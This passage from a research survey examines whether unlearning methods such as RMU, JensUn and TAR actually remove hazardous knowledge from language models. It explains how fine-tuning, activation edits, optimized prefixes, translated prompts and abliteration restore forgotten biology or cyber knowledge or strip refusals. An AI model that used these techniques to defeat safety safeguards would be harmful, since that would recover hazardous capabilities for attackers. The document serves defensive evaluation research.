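RMU did much better than three older unlearning methods on Zephyr, which either left more of the hazardous knowledge or damaged the model badly. But RMU also removed harmless knowledge from related fields. Yi-34B's score fell from 57.2 to 22.3 percent on the virology part of MMLU, and from 84 to 46 percent on computer security. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage.

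They also looked for hidden knowledge. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from a model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They took this to suggest that RMU does more than "mask or hide the information superficially". They then ran the gradient-based jailbreak GCG on two questions. It got an answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing.

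Two questions are very few for a claim about robustness, and the same paper contains evidence that the knowledge wasn't removed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. In an appendix, they report that further training on the cybersecurity text restored the cybersecurity score. They placed this attack outside their threat model because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before it offers the model to users. Recovery by fine-tuning therefore doesn't break RMU as a defense for such a company, but it does contradict the claim that the knowledge is gone.

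### Ten harmless examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared the RMU version of Zephyr that Li's team had released with two models trained for the study. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), a general unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely. The other was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. The DPO model was the baseline because the case for unlearning depends on unlearning being harder to undo than refusal training.

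The original Zephyr scored 64.4 percent on the biology questions in their tests. The table gives each protected model's score without an attack and after each attempt to recover the knowledge.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
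| Cancelling certain directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

The ten harmless examples came from material that the models were meant to retain, such as general biology. Training on them lowered general accuracy by less than two percentage points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models fully recovered the hazardous knowledge.

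RMU was easier to undo than refusal training in every test except the last. That test resembles the linear probes in the original paper, which RMU had also passed. Both methods are used to read the answer from the activations, where RMU adds noise, so they can fail even when the facts remain in the weights.

The prefix result matters most for RMU's threat model, because the attacker adds text to the question and does not change the model. The attack is a stronger version of the GCG attack that failed in the original RMU paper. Łucki and colleagues searched for a prefix that would keep the model from detecting a hazardous topic, because detection triggers the noise. They optimized the prefix on only six questions, but it worked across the biology test. They needed access to the model's parameters to find it.

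### What ordinary prompts recovered

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, first tried attacks that any user could carry out. They rephrased the questions, translated them, or put five answered questions on a harmless subject before each one (few-shot prompting). They report that such changes can raise accuracy more than tenfold. The largest increases were with LLMU, one of the older methods that RMU had outperformed. Asking the biology questions in Hindi raised the accuracy of a Llama model with LLMU from 3.0 to 37.4 percent. With RMU, the best prompt raised Zephyr from 14.6 to 29.3 percent and Llama from 10.8 to 21.3 percent. These higher scores are roughly what guessing would give.

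The scores could start below 25 percent because the unlearned models often gave no answer. Zephyr with RMU answered about 37 percent of the questions and got 39 percent of those right. In Hindi it answered about 91 percent and got 32 percent right. The translation therefore made the model answer much more often but recovered little or no knowledge.

Fine-tuning, unlike the prompts, returned both models to about their original scores. After 1,000 steps of training on ordinary web text, Zephyr with RMU scored 65.7 percent, compared with 66.3 percent before unlearning, and Llama scored 72.0 percent, compared with 71.0. A tester who used only the prompts would have found almost nothing wrong with RMU on the same questions.

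*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites a study, also led by Nathaniel Li, in which skilled people used hand-written jailbreaks to get harmful information from an RMU model that had resisted many automated attacks. This is the clearest break of RMU because the attackers used only the kind of access that its threat model allows.

### Hidden or newly taught

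When an attack on an image classifier succeeds, the classifier is clearly at fault, because the attack changes only the image. A relearning attack changes the model, so the attacker may have added the knowledge. A model that answers virology questions after being fine-tuned on virology papers may have learned the answers from those papers. The fine-tuning test in the original RMU paper had this problem, because it used the same text for fine-tuning as for unlearning.

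Łucki and colleagues reduced the problem by using harmless text, though general biology might still help a model work out some answers. Cancelling directions in the activations gives better evidence, because it leaves the weights unchanged and makes the same few corrections for every question. Those corrections could hardly supply the answers to 1,273 different questions, so the score of 64.7 percent strongly suggests that RMU had left the biology knowledge in place.

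Many researchers instead measure how quickly an unlearned model relearns. Deeb and Roger object that this measure has no baseline, since nobody knows how many steps a model would need if the knowledge were really gone. They begin with a stricter definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, and nobody could work out from general knowledge that the year wasn't 1949. Suppose it had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ is the set of weights after unlearning, their mutual information is zero:

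$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0.$$

Someone with the weights could then only guess the year.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that approximates it. They take facts that a method has supposedly removed and split them at random into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. The researchers then train the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. This training can teach the facts in $T$ and undo a general tendency to hide such facts, but it can't teach the facts in $V$. If the model now answers questions about $V$ correctly, it must have kept those facts.

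They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$, then repeated it with a different $V$. One set of facts was the years of major twentieth-century events. Another used exam subjects from MMLU, grouped so that the groups had little in common. A third was WMDP without questions that tested skills or relied on the same information. The unlearning used plain sentences and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so a method had to do more than suppress one format.

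Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, one that trains the model to predict the forget set badly, and one that trains it on wrong answers. After training on $T$, models unlearned with each method regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same training. Applying RMU more strongly did little to prevent this. On the historical dates, they increased its strength until accuracy on the material to be preserved fell to 25 percent, and the model still recovered the dates.

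They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, but the knowledge had to remain in the first half, which unlearning had not changed. Training the model on some of the birthdays raised its accuracy on the others to 83 percent.

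The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, uncovering the facts in $T$ might not reveal those in $V$. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

### Calculating how much returned

The figure of 88 percent is a ratio of two accuracies, which makes recovery look larger than it is because even a model that knows nothing gets some questions right. A hypothetical test with four options shows the difference. Suppose a model scores 65 percent before unlearning, 27 percent after it and 55 percent after a relearning attack. The plain ratio is 55/65, or 85 percent. Subtracting the 25 percent that guessing would give produces

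$$\frac{55-25}{65-25}=\frac{30}{40}=75\%.$$

Three quarters of the above-chance score has returned. To find out how much of it the training could have taught, a tester gives the same training to a control model that never knew the facts. The control model reaches 35 percent, so training alone adds 10 points, perhaps because some questions share information or because the model has got better at eliminating unlikely options. The remaining 55 − 35 = 20 points are evidence of hidden knowledge.

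These 20 points are half of the original 40 above chance, so reporting only the ratio of 85 percent would be misleading. With 157 questions on the test, the margin of error on the difference between the two models is about 11 points, so a gap of 20 is convincing.

Deeb and Roger ran such a control for the invented birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2 percent after training on $T$, which is close to chance for a best result. A control for WMDP or the historical dates would require training a model from scratch without that data. For these sets, they relied on choosing facts with little overlap, so some of the 88 percent may reflect new learning. In the example, a ratio of 88 percent would mean a score of 57 percent, which is still 22 points above the control.

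The invented birthdays also revealed a problem with many unlearning benchmarks. Because no model knew these facts beforehand, Deeb and Roger first taught them by fine-tuning. After unlearning with two of the three methods, the model regained less than 35 percent of its accuracy, close to what guessing would give if the original model answered nearly everything correctly. With the third, RMU, the recovery rate was still high. A method can therefore look effective on recently taught facts but fail on knowledge from the original training, which is where hazardous knowledge comes from.

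### Why harmless text restores knowledge

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless text brings the knowledge back. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, attributed the recovery to the text's subject matter. It reported that when a model had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, descriptions of Harry Potter restored the most knowledge, text about wizards in general less, and meaningless filler the least.

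*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found two flaws in this comparison. The collections of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger collection gave the model more training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a measurement at the end could miss the peak. With the same number of training steps on each collection and recovery measured at its peak, the filler restored about as much Harry Potter knowledge as the relevant text did.

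The paper attributes relearning more to the form of the training sentences than to their subject. The experiment used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. The model first unlearned ten authors and was then tested on their full names. Further training on other facts about those ten, such as where they were born, often brought back nothing. Training on questions that asked for the full names of different authors quickly brought back the forgotten names. Measured by character edits, the name questions were about twice as similar to the forgotten ones as the other facts were (0.45 against 0.23, where 1 means identical). The paper proposes rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, and reports that this consistently suppresses relearning.

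The TOFU experiment separates form from subject well, but it uses facts that the model learned through fine-tuning and states them in very uniform sentences. Deeb and Roger's birthday results give reason to doubt that hazardous knowledge from the original training would behave the same way. The new analysis of BLUR has a different weakness. It scores answers with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that an answer shares, in order, with the original model's answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) found that this score agrees poorly with people's judgments of whether an answer is correct. An unlearned model that produces gibberish could also score higher just by writing normal sentences again. Whichever explanation is right, an attacker may not need any hazardous text to restore hazardous knowledge.

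### Measuring the change inside the model

Since a model's answers can't distinguish removal from hiding, some researchers examine the weights. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, using the squared gradient of the loss. They collect these values into a list $F$ before unlearning and $F'$ after it, and calculate the relative change

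$$\frac{\|F-F'\|}{\|F\|}\times 100\%.$$

They do this for the hazardous text, harmless text from the same fields, and general text from Wikipedia. A precise method would produce a large change for the hazardous text and very little change for the other two.

For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, the change was 7.05 percent for the hazardous text, 6.04 percent for harmless text from the same fields and 0.24 percent for Wikipedia. RMU therefore has little effect on unrelated subjects, but it changes harmless biology and computing text almost as much as the dangerous kind. TRIAGE classifies RMU as "partially localized" and a variant called Adaptive-RMU as "collateral dominant", meaning that harmless neighboring text changes at least as much as the target. These labels overstate the difference, because RMU changed the hazardous text only about 1 percentage point more than the neighboring text, and the margin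 of error on the neighboring text alone is 1.19 points.

Ataee and Triantafillou also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. RMU raised it about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and 100-fold on the neighboring text, and left it unchanged on Wikipedia. A model that had never read certain virology papers would probably predict them much better than this. These figures fit the view that RMU disrupts the model when a topic comes up.

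Ataee and Triantafillou compared unlearning methods, twelve in all, across four models and three benchmarks, and found that methods with similar test scores could change a model in very different ways. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the methods changed the sensitivity of the weights by less than 1 percent on every kind of text. The researchers caution that a large change does not prove the knowledge was removed. RMU, for example, made large changes, but fine-tuning could still bring the knowledge back.

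### Newer methods and their tests

Developers still use RMU as a baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. Better general accuracy is useful, but a lower WMDP score means little because RMU already brings Zephyr's score close to chance without removing the knowledge.

Newer evaluations also have to consider more ways of recovering supposedly unlearned knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou cite work in which a single fine-tuning step restored it, and other work in which quantization did. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and people routinely use it to run a model on cheaper hardware.

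Singh and colleagues, including AutoAttack developers Croce and Hein, claim "almost irreversible forgetting" for a method called JensUn. JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about the forgotten facts while keeping its other outputs the same. Some older methods instead make the correct answer less and less likely. Their loss has no lower limit, so long training eventually ruins the model. JensUn uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and can't exceed a fixed value.

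This choice also makes training start gently. If the model gives the desired token a probability of $q$, the total size of the gradient on its output scores is

$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}\quad\text{for JensUn, and}\quad 2(1-q)\quad\text{for the usual loss.}$$

At the start of training, the model is very unlikely to reply "No idea". With $q=0.001$, the gradient is about 0.007 for JensUn and 2 for the usual loss. A large gradient this early damages the model before the loss term that protects its other knowledge has any effect. With JensUn, the unlearning term and the protective term stay roughly balanced, so training can continue for longer.

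Singh and colleagues tested each fact the model was supposed to forget with up to 15 paraphrases of the question, alone and after several answered questions on other subjects. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version, the same worst-case rule used to measure robust accuracy on images. Several existing methods did much worse under this rule than in tests with a single question. JensUn reduced accuracy to zero on a set of less prominent facts that Llama 3.2 3B had known.

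They then tried to recover the forgotten facts. They fine-tuned the model on unrelated topics, on the harmless text from the unlearning stage, and on some of the forgotten facts while testing on others. They also quantized it to 8 and 4 bits. After unlearning with JensUn, the model recovered little or nothing, and they report that JensUn was the only method in their comparison to resist relearning.

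These attacks include the kind of fine-tuning that undid RMU, and the tests used knowledge from the model's original training, as Deeb and Roger recommend. But JensUn's developers ran the attacks themselves, and they tested general facts instead of hazardous knowledge. The knowledge may also remain in the model, because JensUn trains a model to answer "No idea", which it could learn to do without losing the fact, much as a model learns to refuse. Łucki and colleagues restored most of a refusal-trained model's score with ten examples. An independent team could test JensUn more severely by cancelling directions in the model's activations, an attack that recovered RMU's entire score without teaching the model anything.

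## Safeguards meant to survive changes to a model's weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and switch off its filters. A safeguard for such a model therefore has to be part of the weights and survive changes to them. Most safeguards don't survive, and fine-tuning on just ten harmless examples undid RMU. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build a safeguard that would in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They claimed in the first version of the paper that their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Within months, another team restored most of the hazardous knowledge in 1,000 steps, in some cases just by repeating the original attacks.

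### Training against simulated attacks

TAR is a form of adversarial training in which the defender repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks, rather than changes to an image's pixels, and trains the model so that those attacks fail.

The method starts with an unlearning step, similar to RMU, that pushes the activations for hazardous text toward random vectors. This step alone lowered the WMDP biology score of Llama 3 8B from 70.5 to 27.3 percent, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6 percent on average.

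The main stage has 750 rounds. In each round, the defender fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much protection is left. The defender then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that more protection would survive. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after an attack, TAR looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

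The first term is small when the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge. The second is small when the model keeps its other abilities, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between them. Computing the exact gradient would require tracing the effect of every original weight through all 64 steps, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

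Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious choice for $L_{\text{TR}}$, which is to maximize the attacker's loss. The model learned to make the loss jump at the start of the attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. Entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability, worked better. Training the attacked model toward high entropy eventually kept the attacker's loss high for all 64 steps.

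### The original tests

The revised paper tests TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. Most ran for 500 steps. The attacks differed in data, learning rate (the size of each training step), schedule for changing that rate, optimizer, batch size and number of steps. Some changed all the weights, while others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and uses fewer computing resources. The table gives WMDP accuracy, averaged over the attacks where it applies.

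| Subject | No defense | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Tamirisa and colleagues reported several weaknesses themselves. TAR lowered accuracy in other subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. It was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates not used in its training. When the defense held, the attack also damaged the model's general abilities, so an ordinary user whose data happened to include hazardous text could end up with a bad model. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, and training on economics texts raised economics scores by five points. A separate version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. After attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of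 the time, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

An earlier version of TAR failed against two attacks that fine-tuned the model first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, raising its biology score to 58.7 percent on average. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to TAR's training, and the average fell to 29.7 percent. This shows that a defender can repair a known weakness, but it also means that two of the 26 test attacks were longer versions of the one used in TAR's training.

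As with image defenses, an average can hide the attacks that work. If 24 of 26 attacks leave a model at 28 percent and two raise it to 65 percent, the average is only 31 percent. In the first version of the TAR paper, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, which had largely defeated TAR.

### The retest by Qi and colleagues

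These counts come from Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released in December 2024. The team, which included Carlini, retested TAR's public biology model. They first repeated three of the original attacks with the original code and settings, running each with five random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the training data.

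The TAR paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. In the retest, the most successful of the five runs for each attack raised accuracy above 60 percent. The published results were within the range of the new runs but were not the worst outcomes for the defense.

An attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result. If an attack works with 30 percent of seeds, an attacker who runs it with five seeds has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who runs it once has a 70 percent chance of seeing it fail.

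Different random seeds were enough to make the original attacks succeed sometimes. Qi and colleagues then replaced the TAR team's training program with a standard one, which made the attacks more stable and generally more successful. Changing the learning-rate schedule had the same effect. One original attack started with a low learning rate, raised it over 30 steps and then kept it constant. When Qi and colleagues raised it over 100 steps and then gradually lowered it, the attack consistently recovered most of the biology score.

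On the model protected by TAR, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suspect that these caused huge changes to the weights and wrecked the model before it could recover the knowledge. With the new schedule's slower start, the loss fell smoothly. TAR therefore seems to have had much the same problem as the image defenses that masked their gradients, since it interfered with a common way of running the attack but left the weakness in place. Fine-tuning on harmless biology text also restored most of the score, which suggests that the knowledge had never been removed.

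The first public version of TAR could fail even without any change to its weights. When Qi and colleagues put the test questions in the model's normal chat format and graded its written answers, its biology accuracy rose from about 25 percent to more than 45 percent. The second version fixed this problem but became too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, another defense for open-weight models. Its original evaluation always presented the training data in the same order. When they shuffled the data, the worst of five runs at two of the three learning rates left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which compares RepNoise with a new defense called BECON, shows how misleading one seed can be. In one test, RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 15.74, 44.35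 and 36.91 with three seeds, while BECON scored between 24 and 28 each time. RepNoise did better than BECON on the first seed but worse on average.

### The TAR team's reply

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in an appendix to their revised paper. They had found a lot of hazardous text in the data meant to preserve TAR's general abilities, and they say this text caused the weakness with chat-formatted questions. After cleaning the data and retraining, they no longer saw the weakness.

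Tamirisa and colleagues also found that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so their test attacks presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected this, the results of 1,000-step attacks varied, as Qi and colleagues had found. Tamirisa and colleagues maintain that protection is consistent for 500 steps against nearly all their attacks, and in the revised paper they claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

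The retest used 1,000-step attacks, so it doesn't directly refute this narrower claim. But an attacker who has failed after 500 steps can continue. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which extends this kind of testing to six defenses, points out that the attacker alone decides how much fine-tuning to do.

### Why weight changes are harder to cover

An attacker who alters a CIFAR-10 image can change 3,072 numbers, each by a small amount. Llama 3 8B has about eight billion weights, and there is no accepted limit on how much an attacker may change them. TAR's threat model instead limits the attacker's computing power. It assumes that attackers won't use a large fraction of the computing power that the original training took, because they could then train their own model without safeguards.

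That still leaves many possible attacks. The TAR tests varied seven settings. With only three options for each, there would be $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations, and 26 attacks would cover about 1 percent of them. Testing each combination takes a full training run, or several if the random seed affects the result.

TAR is trained against an even smaller sample of attacks. Its protection extends somewhat beyond that sample, since simulating 64-step attacks can protect a model for several hundred steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that longer simulations gave longer protection. But a slower start, a different order of the data or a switch to LoRA was enough to defeat TAR, so a defender can't assume that it covers attacks even slightly different from those used in training.

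In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If so, a defense can only make the attack harder, which Tamirisa and colleagues accept. Qi and colleagues suggest stating claims about such defenses the way testers rate safes. A TL-15 rating, for instance, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

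### TamperBench

A rating of this kind needs a standard test, which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built in *TamperBench*. They tested how well 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters kept refusing harmful requests after nine kinds of attack. Five of the models had extra defenses, including TAR. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

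The harmfulness score ranged from 0 to 1 and depended on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The attack also had to preserve at least 90 percent of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the search could select an attack that made a model compliant but useless. The most harmful version of one model, Qwen3-8B, scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 percent.

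Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One of these, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 0.64 before any attack, so not all of its harmfulness came from tampering. In smaller tests of larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. It also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45 to 18 percent before any attack, though Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of this loss to answers in the wrong format. Part of TAR's apparent protection may therefore be due to the weakened model writing worse answers. These tests covered only refusal, so they don't establish how well TAR prevents the recovery of biology knowledge.

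Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. They then tuned two defenses against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. One of them, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a strong attack, no version of either defense kept the score below 0.82 on any model. A defense can thus work well against a narrow threat, such as accidental damage from a few harmful examples, and be almost useless against someone trying to remove it.

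### Attacks without fine-tuning

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defenses, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Their main attack, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress an internal signal associated with refusing. They tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted the attack as successful on a request if any version produced an answer that a judge model classified as harmful. They also tested a single version, chosen because it worked well on a separate set of requests.

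The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Defense and benchmark | No attack | One chosen edit | Best of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

Kuo and colleagues give two different figures for TAR on AdvBench and HarmBench. The 33 percent figure looks wrong because a single edit already reached 40 percent.

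The evidence against SEAM is strong, since one edit was enough on two of the three benchmarks and five edits raised the HarmBench rate to 90 percent. The evidence against TAR is weaker because one edit did almost nothing on BeaverTails, and taking the best of 96 gives the judge 96 chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly called 1 percent of answers harmful, and its errors were independent, it would count 62 percent of requests as successful even if no edit worked. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own TAR models, using simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64.

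Both defenses are claimed to resist fine-tuning, so by the usual standard this attack doesn't break them. But someone who has the weights isn't limited to fine-tuning, so *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete form of tamper resistance.

Kuo and colleagues then trained models to resist abliteration. On a small Gemma model protected by TAR, this lowered the attack's success rate from 76 to 55 percent. As with TAR's own repairs, adding a known attack to the training helped against that attack.

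### Tampering as a test of private models

A developer can learn from weight-changing attacks even when it plans to keep the weights private. Its main concern in that case is new jailbreaks, which it can't test because nobody has invented them yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks on a model's internals predict how well it will resist unfamiliar prompts.

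The researchers used eight unlearning methods to reduce hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, producing 64 versions, and added a public TAR model. They attacked each version with five methods that change the prompt and six that change the weights or activations. They hadn't used the prompt attacks in training, so those attacks stood in for future jailbreaks.

Across the 65 models, the success of prompt attacks correlated with the success of fine-tuning and of attacks on the activations. Models vulnerable to one attack also tended to be vulnerable to others, and three underlying factors explained 89 percent of the variation. Fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best prompt attack. The table gives biology accuracy for the best version from four of the methods.

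| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best tampering attack did better than the best prompt attack for all eight methods, so if fine-tuning recovers little knowledge, prompts will probably recover little too. But the gain from tampering is a poor guide to the size of the gain from prompts. For the best version from each method, the two gains have a correlation of only about 0.4, calculated from the published scores, though eight models are too few to fix that figure precisely. Representation rerouting, for example, lost nearly all its protection to tampering and almost none to prompts.

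The prediction's accuracy also depends on the strength of the attacks used to make it. Che and colleagues got no more than 36 percent from their best TAR model, while Qi and colleagues got more than 60 percent from the public one. The two teams may not have tested the same version, but a developer relying on the lower figure could badly underestimate what an attacker could recover. The prompt attacks were also all known methods, and a future jailbreak may work differently.

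### Estimating the worst case before release

Fine-tuning is itself the threat for an open-weight model, because attackers can change the weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta reportedly didn't test fine-tuning attacks before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss for harmful use to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

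This test is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses, but it gives only a lower bound on the risk because the developer can't try every attack. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the same reason. A developer may have more computing power and expertise than most attackers, which makes the estimate more useful, but it still has to choose particular data and training settings. People can also afford more kinds of attack after release, as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Casper and colleagues report that people download the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI can't recall those copies if someone later finds a stronger attack.

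## Removing knowledge by never training on it

The safeguards for open-weight models were mostly added after the models had learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead keep that material out of the training data. How the developer trained the model then supports the claim that it was never trained on the material, without anyone having to infer this from failed attacks. The claim that the model lacks the knowledge in that material is separate.

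### Exact unlearning

Machine unlearning began as a way to remove personal records from trained models. European data protection law lets people ask a company to erase their data, but a model trained on the data may have memorized it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning by comparing two procedures. One trains a model on all the data and then unlearns a person's records, and the other trains a model without those records. Training involves random choices, so each procedure can produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if the two procedures have the same probability of producing any given model.

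Retraining from scratch without the records meets this definition automatically. Bourtoule and colleagues say this gives the person a certificate of removal. The weights alone can't prove removal, because two runs on the same data can produce different weights and runs on different data can produce the same weights. The proof therefore depends on how the model was trained, and the definition assumes that the company follows the procedure honestly.

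Retraining the whole model after every request takes a lot of computation, so the paper proposes a faster procedure called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The company divides the data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each record is in only one shard, so deleting it means retraining only one model. The company also trains each model on its shard in slices and saves the weights before adding each new slice, so it can restart from the last version saved before the record was added.

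With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (how often the correct class was among the model's top five answers) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced this loss to about two points, but the guarantee doesn't cover that other data.

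The advantage also shrinks as requests accumulate. Eight requests spread at random over 20 shards affect about seven of them on average, and 60 requests affect about 19. A language model built this way would be a committee of 20 weaker models, each trained on a twentieth of the text.

Exact unlearning also has a threat model. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee for sharded training covers people who choose what to delete without reacting to the model. If they see its predictions first, their requests may depend on how the company randomly divided the data, and the division left after deletion is then no longer like a fresh random one. The paper obtains a guarantee for such requests by drawing the shards independently, so a record can be in several of them.

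### Certified removal

Certified removal relaxes the definition so that a company can adjust the existing weights instead of retraining. Chuan Guo and colleagues set out a widely used version in 2020. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $\mathcal{D}$ the data, $x$ the record to remove, and $M$ the procedure that removes it. Removal is $\varepsilon$-certified if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

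$$e^{-\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{P}\big[M(A(\mathcal{D}),\mathcal{D},x)\in T\big]}{\mathbb{P}\big[A(\mathcal{D}\setminus x)\in T\big]}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The numerator is the probability that training on all the data and then removing the record produces a model in $T$. The denominator is the probability that retraining without the record produces one. When $\varepsilon$ is 0, the two probabilities are equal and the unlearning is exact.

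Like a certificate for an image classifier, this bound covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because any attack is just further processing of the finished model. If a relearning attack succeeds 10 percent of the time on a retrained model, it can succeed at most about 11 percent of the time after certified removal with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The bound holds only if the attacker has no copy of the original model, because comparing the two models could reveal what the company removed.

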